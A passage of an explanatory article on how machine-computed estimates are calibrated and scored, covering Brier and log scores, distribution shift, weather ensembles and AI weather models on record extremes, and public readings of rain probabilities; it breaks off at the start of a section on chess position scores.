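# How machines estimate outcomes from past cases, and when their numbers can be trusted as forecasts

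## What separates an estimate, a heuristic and a calibrated forecast

An estimate is a number that a machine computes from past cases for an outcome nobody yet knows. A weather service estimates the chance of rain tomorrow, hospital software estimates a patient's risk of a dangerous infection, a property website estimates the price of an unsold house, and a chess program estimates the value of a position in an unfinished game. The theory for judging such estimates is older than most of the machines, and much of it comes from weather forecasting, where the outcome is known the next day and forecasts accumulate quickly.

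Some estimates are calibrated forecasts, which are stated probabilities that match how often the event happens among all the cases given that probability. For example, if it rains on about 70% of the days for which a weather service announces a 70% chance, a reader can take the 70% at face value. Other estimates are learned heuristics, which come from training a system to make good choices. They may rank the options very well without their values matching any frequency. A reader who sees 0.8 cannot tell from the number alone which kind of estimate it is, and acting on the wrong interpretation can cost money.

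### From past cases to a number

Suppose a grower wants to know whether an apple tree has a blight that will destroy its crop. The grower has photographs of leaves from several thousand earlier trees and a record of what happened to each tree.

The simplest method is to look up the earlier trees whose leaves most resemble this tree's, and count how many had the blight. If 10 of the 50 closest matches had it, the estimate is 0.2. The estimate depends on what counts as resemblance. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, discusses a proposal to define the "true" chance of rain as its frequency among all days that are alike in every relevant respect. He doubts that anyone could select those days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on the selection. Close matches are also scarce. If there are only two, and both had the blight, a raw count gives an estimate of 1, a certainty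 that two cases can't justify. For repeated trials of one kind, Dawid gives a less extreme formula, which starts from the assumption that every underlying rate is equally likely. After r events in n cases, the estimate is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so two out of two gives 3/4.

Fitting a model uses all the trees at once. A designer picks a formula with adjustable parameters that turns a photograph into a probability, and a computer adjusts the parameters until the probabilities score as well as possible against what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) present this as a general method in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain that the method yields the best approximation to the real probabilities within the chosen family of formulas, which may still be poor. A model will also return a number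 for a tree unlike any in the collection, whereas looking at the nearest matches would at least show how different they are from it.

A model can also be trained to score options for a decision without estimating probabilities. Suppose the crew has time to spray 50 trees out of 100. It only needs a score that puts the right trees at the top, and doubling every score would leave the same 50 trees there. Training that rewards only good choices depends on the order of the scores, so it doesn't push their values towards frequencies. Gneiting and Raftery describe an example, the zero-one score, which gives a reward only if the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurs. The reward is the same whether the forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

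This is why a learned heuristic can rank options very well without being a probability. That becomes a problem when someone compares its value with something outside the ranking, such as the price of spraying. Whichever method produced a number, one has to check it against outcomes to know whether it is calibrated. An average over badly chosen matches can be far off, and a score trained for making choices may happen to track frequencies.

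### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Dawid describes a check for calibration that groups days by the forecaster's stated chance of rain and finds the share of days in each group on which it rained. Plotting these shares against the stated probabilities gives a reliability diagram, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie on its diagonal. Calibration also applies to prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome at a stated rate. For example, 75% intervals are calibrated if three quarters of them contain the outcome. Some methods guarantee such coverage as long as new cases resemble the old.

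Suppose two systems rate the same 100 trees. System A rates 50 trees at 0.2, and 10 of them turn out to have the blight. It rates the other 50 at 0.8, and 40 of them have it. Both of its points lie on the diagonal. System B sorts the trees into the same two groups but rates them at 0.05 and 0.95. The observed frequencies are still 0.2 and 0.8, so both of B's ratings are too extreme.

Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, points out, we can learn nothing from it about any single answer. A's 0.2 describes 50 trees as a group, and a different calibrated system could give one of those trees 0.4. Similarly, Gopalan and Hu observe that two calibrated forecasts can put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and at 30% without contradiction, because each averages over a different set of days.

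A predictor can also be calibrated over a whole population but wrong for groups within it. Gopalan and Hu imagine a disease predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but wrong for the few with a certain medical history. Their survey describes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which also requires calibration within each of many overlapping subgroups. Dawid's older version of the test checks calibration on subsets of days that anyone could select in advance. In a climate where wet days tend to follow wet days, a forecaster who always gives the frequency of rain so far is calibrated over all days, but on days after a wet one it rains more often than the forecaster said.

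A forecaster who always gives an event's long-run frequency, its base rate, is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between cases. Call this system C. Half of the 100 trees have the blight, so C gives every tree a probability of 0.5. If the crew has time for only 50 trees, using C's forecasts is no better than choosing the trees at random.

C lacks resolution, which is how far forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, measure resolution as the variance of the observed frequencies across the different forecast values. They call it sharpness, but Gneiting and Raftery use that word for how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens. In their sense, B is sharper than A, although both have the same resolution.

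### Scoring the forecasts

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. He worked at the US Weather Bureau and complained that it is often easier to analyse how a forecast will affect one's score than to analyse the weather. His remedy, in its modern form for an event that either happens or doesn't, is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

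where N is the number of forecasts, p the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better and zero is perfect. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for every class of outcome, so for rain and no rain it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out twice as large.) In A's low group, 10 trees contribute 0.8² each and 40 contribute 0.2² each, which makes 8. The high group also makes 8, and 16 over 100 trees is 0.16. The same sum for B gives 0.1825, and for C it gives 0.25.

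Why can't a forecaster game this? Suppose she believes the chance is q and states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term is in her hands. It vanishes when she states what she believes. A score whose expected value is best for an honest statement is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper when nothing else does equally well. Plausible alternatives fail this test. Score the plain gap between p and y, without squaring, and a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects 0.32 if she says so and 0.2 if she says 1. Under Brier's rule the same exaggeration raises her expected score from 0.16 to 0.2.

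The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, and it is possible to separate them again. Within a group of cases that all received the forecast P, and in which the event happened with frequency f, the average squared gap is (P − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over the groups, with each weighted by its share of the cases, and writing b for the base rate, gives the split that Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, introduced:

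Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (P − f)², resolution is the average of (f − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b). The name "reliability" is misleading, because a larger value means worse calibration. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so the forecaster can't change it.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses the three terms as differences between scores. The reliability term is the improvement from replacing every forecast with the frequency observed for it. The resolution is the improvement of those corrected forecasts over a constant base-rate forecast, and the uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast. For B, the correction turns 0.05 and 0.95 into 0.2 and 0.8, so the scores are 0.1825 for the original forecasts, 0.16 for the corrected ones and 0.25 for the constant one. The difference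 between the first two, 0.0225, is the part of B's score due to its scale alone.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers given | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.5 throughout |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1825 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
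| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The logarithmic score in the table is the average of −log of the probability given to what actually happened. It too is strictly proper, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended Murphy's split to proper scores in general. For quantities such as temperature, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for "at or below this value" over every possible value. Forecasters also often report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of their Brier score to that of a reference forecast. Against C, A's skill is 0.36 and B's is 0.27. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Measures of ranking cannot distinguish A from B. The most common, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.80 for both.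 It is the chance that a randomly drawn blighted tree has a higher number than a randomly drawn healthy one, with ties counting half.

In machine learning the usual number for calibration by itself is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |observed frequency − average stated confidence|

where each group, or bin, collects cases with similar stated confidence. When there are many possible answers, practitioners mostly apply it only to the answer with the highest probability. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calls ECE perhaps the most widely used measure of calibration, and then lists reasons to distrust it. The result depends on how one draws the bins. It also runs too high when bins hold few cases: if someone rightly says 0.5 on ten occasions, the observed frequency will still miss 0.5 by about 0.12 on average.

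In its exact form, without bins, ECE can also jump when forecasts change only slightly. If half the trees are certain to be blighted and half are certain to be healthy, a forecast of 0.5 for every tree has an ECE of zero. Changing the forecasts to 0.501 for the blighted trees and 0.499 for the healthy ones raises the ECE to 0.499, even though the new forecasts are, if anything, better.

Above all, a model can have a low ECE and still forecast poorly, as C shows. This happens with real models too. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods for simplifying large collections of decision trees into models that people can read. Among the readable models, the one with the lowest ECE had a much worse Brier score than its rivals. It gave an average probability of 0.723 and was right 71.7% of the time, whereas the paper's own method averaged 0.910 and was right 86.1% of the time.

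### What a wrong scale costs

The grower can spray a tree for 10, and spraying saves a crop worth 100. It pays whenever the chance of blight is above 10/100, or 0.1. (Gopalan and Hu get the same threshold for an umbrella, if carrying it for nothing costs 0.1 and getting wet costs 0.9.)

A grower who uses A sees 0.2 for the low group, sprays all 50 trees in it and pays 500. One who uses B sees 0.05 and doesn't spray them, expecting to lose 50 × 0.05 × 100 = 250, half the price of spraying. But 10 of the trees have the blight, so this grower loses 1,000. Both growers also pay 500 to spray the high group. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) call the benefit to A's user predictable performance, which means that the average result calculated beforehand from a calibrated forecast matches the actual average.

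Calibration does not always lead to better decisions. C's user sees 0.5 everywhere, so he sprays everything and spends 1,000, the same as A's user. At this price, A's resolution saves no money. If the price of spraying rises to 40, the users of A and B both spray only the high group, spending 2,000 and losing 10 crops worth 1,000 in total in the low group. C's user still sprays everything and pays 4,000. B's distorted scale does no harm at this price, because the spraying threshold of 0.4 lies between B's two numbers, as it does between A's.

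So B misleads only those users whose threshold falls between 0.05 and 0.2, or between 0.8 and 0.95. Gneiting and Raftery report that each proper score amounts to a weighting of the possible thresholds, and that the Brier score weights them all equally. Consistent with this, B's extra loss per tree, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is 0.01125 of the value of a crop, half of the 0.0225 that B loses on the Brier score. The logarithmic score puts B so close to the useless C because it gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where a user acts on small risks or demands near certainty.

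### When the new cases differ from the old

All of this assumed that future trees resemble the trees on file. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases people use it on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) classifies the types of shift, and later explainers such as *Dataset Shifts* follow its classification. Three types matter here.

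The inputs may change while their link to the outcome stays the same. Suppose the grower buys an orchard with many more spotted trees, but a tree with given leaves is as likely to be blighted as before. This change often still makes forecasts less accurate. A's low group might have contained some trees with a real chance of 0.1 and others with 0.3, averaging 0.2. If the low group in the new orchard is mostly 0.3 trees, a forecast of 0.2 is too low, although no individual tree's chance has changed.

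The base rate may change while diseased and healthy trees each look the same as before. After a dry spring, for example, fewer trees have the blight, but those that do have the usual spots. The link between appearance and disease may also change. If a new strain of the fungus leaves hardly any spots, a lack of spots becomes weaker evidence that a tree is healthy. Old cases are then a poor guide, and the grower needs new trees with known outcomes.

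A changed base rate is the friendly case, since arithmetic can repair it. In the original 100 trees, A put 40 of the 50 blighted trees in the high group and 10 of the 50 healthy ones. Those shares, 0.8 and 0.2, stay put when only the base rate moves. Bayes' rule gives

P(blight | high) = P(high | blight) × P(blight) / [P(high | blight) × P(blight) + P(high | healthy) × P(healthy)]

With a base rate of 0.5, the rule gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 for the high group, which matches A's forecast. If the base rate falls to 0.2, A's 0.8 should become 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its 0.2 for the low group should become 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06.

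Sun and colleagues state the general correction. If w₁ is the new base rate divided by the old one, and w₀ the same ratio for the event not happening, a calibrated p becomes

w₁p / [w₁p + w₀(1 − p)]

Here w₁ is 0.4 and w₀ is 1.6, which comes to dividing the odds by four. The formula presupposes calibration. Feed it B's 0.95 and it returns 0.83, when the observed frequency is 0.5. Sun and colleagues therefore recalibrate first, on plentiful old cases, and correct for the base rate afterwards. (Recalibration means adjusting the stated probabilities after training, using cases with known outcomes; temperature scaling, which tempers all of a classifier's confidences with a single setting, is one common form.)

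If nobody makes the correction, A's Brier score stays at 0.16. The events have become easier to predict, with uncertainty down from 0.25 to 0.16, and this exactly offsets the loss in accuracy from the uncorrected forecasts. A constant forecast of 0.2 would now also score 0.16, while a corrected A would score 0.118. The grower keeps spraying the low group, which has grown to 68 trees in every 100, and so spends 680 to save four crops worth 400 in total.

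The new photographs alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred. Tasche (2023) explains that different combinations of inputs and outcomes can fit the same inputs perfectly. Suppose A now puts 32 trees in every 100 in the high group. If only the base rate has changed, 20 of the 100 are blighted, but if only the mix of leaves has changed and A's numbers still hold, about 39 are. The photographs are the same either way, so the grower must assume one kind of shift or inspect some trees.

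Calibration depends on both the system and the population it is applied to. A strictly proper score rewards accurate probabilities on the training cases, but *Confidence Is Not a Promise* stresses that this guarantees nothing on a new distribution. Oakes (1985), replying to Dawid, made the general point that for any forecasting rule, one can construct a world in which it is miscalibrated by letting events happen at a different rate from the one it forecasts.

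### What more knowledge would remove

In the original orchard, A gives a tree a 0.2 probability of blight. Blight may strike one in five such trees at random, or A may be missing something. Randomness that remains however much one learns is called aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge about how the outcomes arise is called epistemic uncertainty. A single probability does not distinguish them. For example, Dawid's formula gives 1/2 both when there are no past cases and after 500 events in 1,000 cases, but one further event raises the first estimate to 2/3 and barely changes the second.

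The Brier score doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty either. Gopalan and Hu note that a large squared error may mean that nature is random, or that it is regular but too complicated for the chosen family of models. What counts as chance also depends partly on what the modeller measures and which models they use. A soil test might pick out the 10 blighted trees in A's low group, which would show that what looked like chance was a missing measurement. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about adding new features, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes it about richer models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes dropping both terms and asking instead how much a given way of collecting data would improve a given decision.

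I think the distinction survives if one says which knowledge is meant.

The distinction stays useful as long as one says which further knowledge is meant. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition does not fit how the field measures it. In an orchard version of his counterexample, all the photographs come from a valley where each tree independently has an even chance of blight. On the hill, either every tree has blight or none does, and the valley trees give no evidence about which. A million more valley photographs would not reduce the grower's uncertainty about a hill tree, but inspecting one hill tree would remove it completely.

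Engineers commonly test for missing knowledge by training several copies of a model and treating disagreement among them as a sign of it. Young proves that under one kind of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the amount of missing knowledge stays the same. Under another, the disagreement reflects the copies' random starting settings.

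## Weather forecasts and the chance of rain

Weather services also produce several versions of a forecast and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. They find out within days whether the disagreement was about the right size, an advantage that most others who make estimates don't have.

### How a service arrives at 30%

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each cell. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to compute these values a short time later, and repeats this step until it reaches the time being forecast. The starting values are estimates because stations, balloons and satellites don't measure every cell. The weather service fills the gaps by combining new observations with its previous forecast.

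Small errors in the starting state grow as the simulation runs. Weather services therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, often varying some of its internal settings too. This set of runs is called an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses an ensemble of 50 runs. If 15 of them show rain in a town tomorrow afternoon, the raw estimate of the chance of rain is 30%.

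The last step is recalibration. If it rained on 40% of the earlier days when about 15 of the 50 members had rain, the service can announce 40%. In practice, statisticians fit a formula to old forecasts and outcomes, so they don't need many days with exactly 15 members with rain. *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) reports that the US National Weather Service was already preparing statistical probabilities for many variables.

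### Why forecasters could become calibrated

The National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the American public nationwide in 1965. Forecasters chose the percentages by judgement, and researchers wanted to know whether they were reliable. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three experiments in four of the service's offices. In the first, forecasters gave ranges for temperature. In the second, they estimated the chance of rain at a point and over an area. The third tested how a guidance forecast affected their own rain probabilities. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results from experiments and from routine forecasting, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest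 temperatures.

Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to calibration. Outcomes arrive quickly and cases accumulate, so forecasters can soon distinguish their errors from chance. Over 20 days given a 30% chance of rain, luck alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 10 percentage points, but over 1,000 such days by only about 1.5. The same kinds of fronts and showers also return every year, so what a forecaster learns from one season helps in the next. Finally, the Brier score gave forecasters a reason to state the probability they believed.

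Calibration is harder to achieve and to check when any of these conditions is missing. The debate over machine forecasts has concentrated on record heat and violent storms because they are rare and often unlike earlier cases.

### Ensembles that are too narrow

If the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the ensemble's average should miss the outcome by about as much as the members differ from that average. Meteorologists check this by dividing the spread of the members (their standard deviation) by the typical error of the ensemble average. A ratio near 1 means the spread is right, and a lower ratio means it is too small. They can also sort the members' forecasts and note where the outcome falls among them. With fifty members there are 51 possible positions, so the outcome should be higher than every forecast only about 2% of the time.

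Raw ensembles tend to fail both checks for weather near the ground. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined ECMWF's temperature forecasts over land for 2022. The ratio was 0.65 to 0.7 at short range and rose to about 0.88 at five days. The actual temperature was also above all the members far more often than below them, so the runs were too cool as well as too similar to one another.

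One reason is that all 50 members share a model. If the model handles still, cold nights badly, every member makes the same mistake, and varying the starting state won't reveal it. A grid cell also averages over hills and valleys whose temperatures differ.

A common remedy, ensemble model output statistics, replaces the members with a bell curve. Leaving out a seasonal term, the version that Wessel and colleagues used is

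centre = a + b × (ensemble average)

variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance)

They fitted the four constants to forecasts and outcomes from 2018 and 2019, separately for each place and forecast range, and then applied them to 2022. Suppose the members average 30°C with a standard deviation of 1, and past errors give a = 0.5, b = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 1.5. The corrected curve is centred on 30.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A bell curve fitted to the raw members gives about a 2% chance of exceeding 32°C, while the corrected curve gives about 17%. Someone deciding whether to open a cooling centre could reasonably act on the 17% figure and ignore the 2% one.

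### A score for the whole range of outcomes

The Brier score judges one event at a time, such as exceeding 32°C. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole forecast distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, y is the outcome, and the bracket equals 1 once z reaches y and 0 before that. For an ensemble, the integral equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random. Lower scores are better. If three members give 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the outcome is 21, the score is 1.67 − 0.89, or 0.78 degrees. A single forecast of 20 would score 1 degree, which is its absolute error.

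Some of the new neural-network weather models, which are fitted to decades of past weather, are trained directly on this score. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's FGN, which produces two forecasts for each training case. Its training uses a "fair" version of the score, which corrects for the small number of forecasts. This version is zero if the outcome falls between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the error of the nearer one.

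A model scores best on average when it draws its two forecasts from the distribution that the weather actually follows. Scattering them as widely as possible does not help, because the draws are independent, and widely scattered draws often land on the same side, far from the outcome. The score has one loophole, since it is zero whenever one forecast is exactly right, wherever the other lies. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which presents ECMWF's own learned ensemble, uses an "almost fair" score that avoids a degeneracy in the fair version.

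### Where a learned ensemble gets its spread

A neural network normally returns the same output for the same input, so its designers have to add variation. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, starts each step from random noise and refines it in several passes into a weather map that fits the two preceding maps. It then uses the new map as input for the next 12-hour step. Repeating the whole process with different noise produces different forecasts, which together form an ensemble.

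FGN draws 32 random numbers at each six-hour step and feeds them into layers throughout the network, so each step needs only one pass. The same 32 numbers act on the whole globe at once, so a draw that warms Paris tends to change the surrounding region coherently, even though training scores each place separately. Alet and colleagues add a second source of variation by training four networks from different random starts and taking an equal share of the ensemble members from each. They intend the four networks to represent missing knowledge and the 32 numbers to represent chance. They call this use of several networks informal, and Young's examples of disagreement that doesn't track missing knowledge are a reason to treat it as informal.

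*AIFS-CRPS* reports that ECMWF's learned ensemble outperformed its physics-based one for most variables and lead times up to about two weeks. For longer forecasts, the learned ensemble was still better on uncorrected output, but the two were about equal after correcting for each model's constant biases.

For ordinary temperatures, the newer learned ensembles are well calibrated without later correction. Wessel and colleagues tested the operational versions of GenCast and FGN on the same 2022 forecasts and found that their spread matched their errors well, although GenCast's was slightly too narrow when it predicted a wide spread. At three days, FGN improved on the CRPS of ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble by 25% and GenCast by 17%. Statistically correcting the width of the ECMWF ensemble improved its CRPS by 14%, over half of FGN's gain.

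### Record heat, cold and wind

Average scores are a poor guide to how well a model forecasts the rare days that matter most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a grid point broke its 1979–2017 record for the month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same event. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

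Over all days, most of the learned models had smaller temperature errors than HRES, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The learned models forecast too few records, and they underestimated record heat by more when the record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They suggest that the models interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical equations still apply in conditions nobody has seen.

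Another possible explanation is that each of these models gives a single forecast, and training that minimises squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and there is a 10% chance of 41°C and a 90% chance of 36°C. The average is 36.5°C, so a perfect forecast of the average would not show the chance of a record. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, which sometimes includes the 41°C day. An evaluation that looks only at days when a record was broken favours HRES for this, and ignores the days when it forecast a record that didn't happen. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues anticipated it and ran a second test on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better.

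Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with three learned models on the records of 2022 and found that their ranking depended heavily on the score used. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast about 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. Aurora, the best calibrated of the learned models, forecast 38, of which 27 were right and 11 were false alarms. HRES ranked first when only the days with records were scored, but last at longer ranges under a score that also counted false alarms. The second score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. After correcting each model's scale, Biegert and colleagues found that all the models carried roughly the same information about records.

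Which model is better therefore depends partly on what a missed record costs compared with a false alarm, and a single forecast settles that question on the user's behalf. An ensemble can state a probability and leave the decision to the user. Wessel and colleagues argue that ensembles are the right things to compare, and give these results for record heat in 2022:

| | ECMWF ensemble, raw | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | GenCast | FGN |
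|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the raw ensemble, at 3 days | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed, divided by the number the probabilities implied, at 3 days | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Share of records above every member, from 12 hours to 5 days | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

In the second row, a calibrated ensemble would have a value of 1. Records occurred about one and a half times as often as the raw ensemble implied, but less often than the corrected ensemble implied. The corrected ensemble's spread was right on average, but a bell curve with the right width for ordinary days can still give the wrong probabilities for extremes. The last row can't be used to test calibration because it covers only records, and even a perfect ensemble would show more than 2% there.

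The result is less certain than it looks in the table, because it covers only one year and one variable and depends on which reconstruction of past weather counts as the truth. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 records for 2022, and ERA5, its long-term reconstruction, contained 622,799. Only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned ensembles' advantage shrank when their forecasts were scored against ERA5, and it reversed for records three days ahead. To help resolve the disagreement, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations. FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the raw ensemble's for forecasts three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. But about half of the station records were higher than any member of the learned ensembles had forecast.

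A local record is also a weak test of whether a model can forecast conditions outside its training data. Google retrained the operational GenCast on weather up to the start of each forecast year, so the training data may already include a local temperature above the 1979–2017 record, from 2019 for example. It may also include similar heat in other places.

### Storms left out of the training data

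A cleaner test is to remove one kind of event from the training data on purpose. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a learned model called FourCastNet on different parts of the record from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. For another, they removed every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so for a third version they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

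The version trained without strong storms forecast everyday weather and the paths of cyclones about as well as the others, but the central pressure of its storms barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm that was already strong, it forecast that the storm would weaken. The version trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as the one trained on all of it, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

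The spread between forecasts also gave no sign of the failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers combined the five trained copies with 51 starting states, and every forecast from the version without strong storms had Lee weakening at first. Its winds actually increased by 140 km/h in a day. A forecaster who relied on the agreement between forecasts would have been confident in a badly wrong prediction.

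The forecasts were better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. A model trained without strong storms from the western Pacific still forecast that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 test storms it matched the model trained on all the data. It seems to have applied what it learned from the Atlantic. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, even though their pressures were as low, probably because they draw their energy from a different process. So whether an event counts as new depends on the process that drives it as well as on how extreme it is. The experiment used a single older model, and Sun and colleagues expect the result to carry over to others but have not tested this.

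More recent models have improved at forecasting storms, but unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave the storm's observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. FGN still forecast peak winds that were too weak, as GenCast did, and its ensemble still had calibration errors. The weak winds may come partly from the training data, because weather maps on a coarse grid smooth out a cyclone's strongest winds.

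WeatherNext Cyclones, built on the same method as FGN, addresses this by training on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as on weather maps. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report that this cut the CRPS for storm intensity by more than half at many ranges, compared with ECMWF's ensemble and an adjusted GenCast. The spread of the storm tracks matched their errors at most ranges, but the spread for intensity was still a little too narrow, and the probabilities of the strongest winds were slightly overconfident. Most of the researchers work at Google, which built the system, and some work at the US National Hurricane Center, where forecasters already use it. They found that adding the system to the Center's usual blend of models gave better intensity forecasts than the blend alone, and they conclude that physics-based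 models still contribute a good deal.

Speed also helps with rare events, because a faster model can run a larger ensemble. The smallest nonzero raw probability that 50 members can give is 2%, while 1,000 members can go down to 0.1%. This matters to users whose protection costs far less than the damage it would prevent. Alet and colleagues found that, for users whose protection costs a thousandth of the loss, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was worth more than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

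Another approach is to add simulated extremes to the training data, one of the remedies that the record study's team proposes, according to KIT (2026), the institute where Zhang works. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) created such an extreme by slightly altering the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model turned it west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. A learned model trained on such storms would also learn the generating model's errors about them.

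### What people take 30% to mean

People can misunderstand a forecast even when its probability is well calibrated. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain meant. Meteorologists mean that rain falls on 3 out of 10 days with a forecast like this one. New York was the only city where a majority chose this meaning. In the European cities, people preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by the interpretation that it would rain over 30% of the area.

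The first mistake, reading a 30% chance of rain as rain for 30% of the day, turns a chance into a certainty. Someone who makes it expects to get wet, and may cancel a picnic that would most likely have stayed dry. Reading the number as the share of the area that will get rain is closer to the truth. If showers are certain to cover 30% of a region but nobody knows which part, each place in it has, on average, a 30% chance of rain. But each place also has a 30% chance if there is a 30% chance that rain will cover the whole region and it will otherwise stay dry, and the outlook for the region is then quite different. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) studies forecasts for both single places and whole areas for this reason.

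Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, found that people were more confused about the event being forecast than about the percentage. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasters state which class of cases the percentage refers to. Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols (2009), in *Probability of Precipitation*, found that people made fewer mistakes when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. A stated chance of no rain is hard to reconcile with the belief that some rain is certain. A forecast that did both might read: "Rain falls here on 3 out of 10 days with a forecast like this, and the other 7 stay dry."

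## Position scores in chess and Go programs

A weather model can run all the way to the day it forecasts, but a program that plays a board game usually can't follow every possible sequence of moves to the end, because there are too many for any computer. It therefore looks only some way ahead and scores each position it reaches, using the score in place of playing out the rest of the game. Researchers call the rule that assigns these scores a value function. When a program learns the rule from earlier games, its scores are learned heuristics, because their purpose is to help it choose a move.

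### Scoring a position without finishing the game

In 1959, Samuel described a program that learned to play checkers on the IBM 704 computer. He estimated that following every path through the game would take 10²¹ centuries, even on a machine that examined three billion moves a second. His program normally looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending. It scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference between the two players' piece counts.

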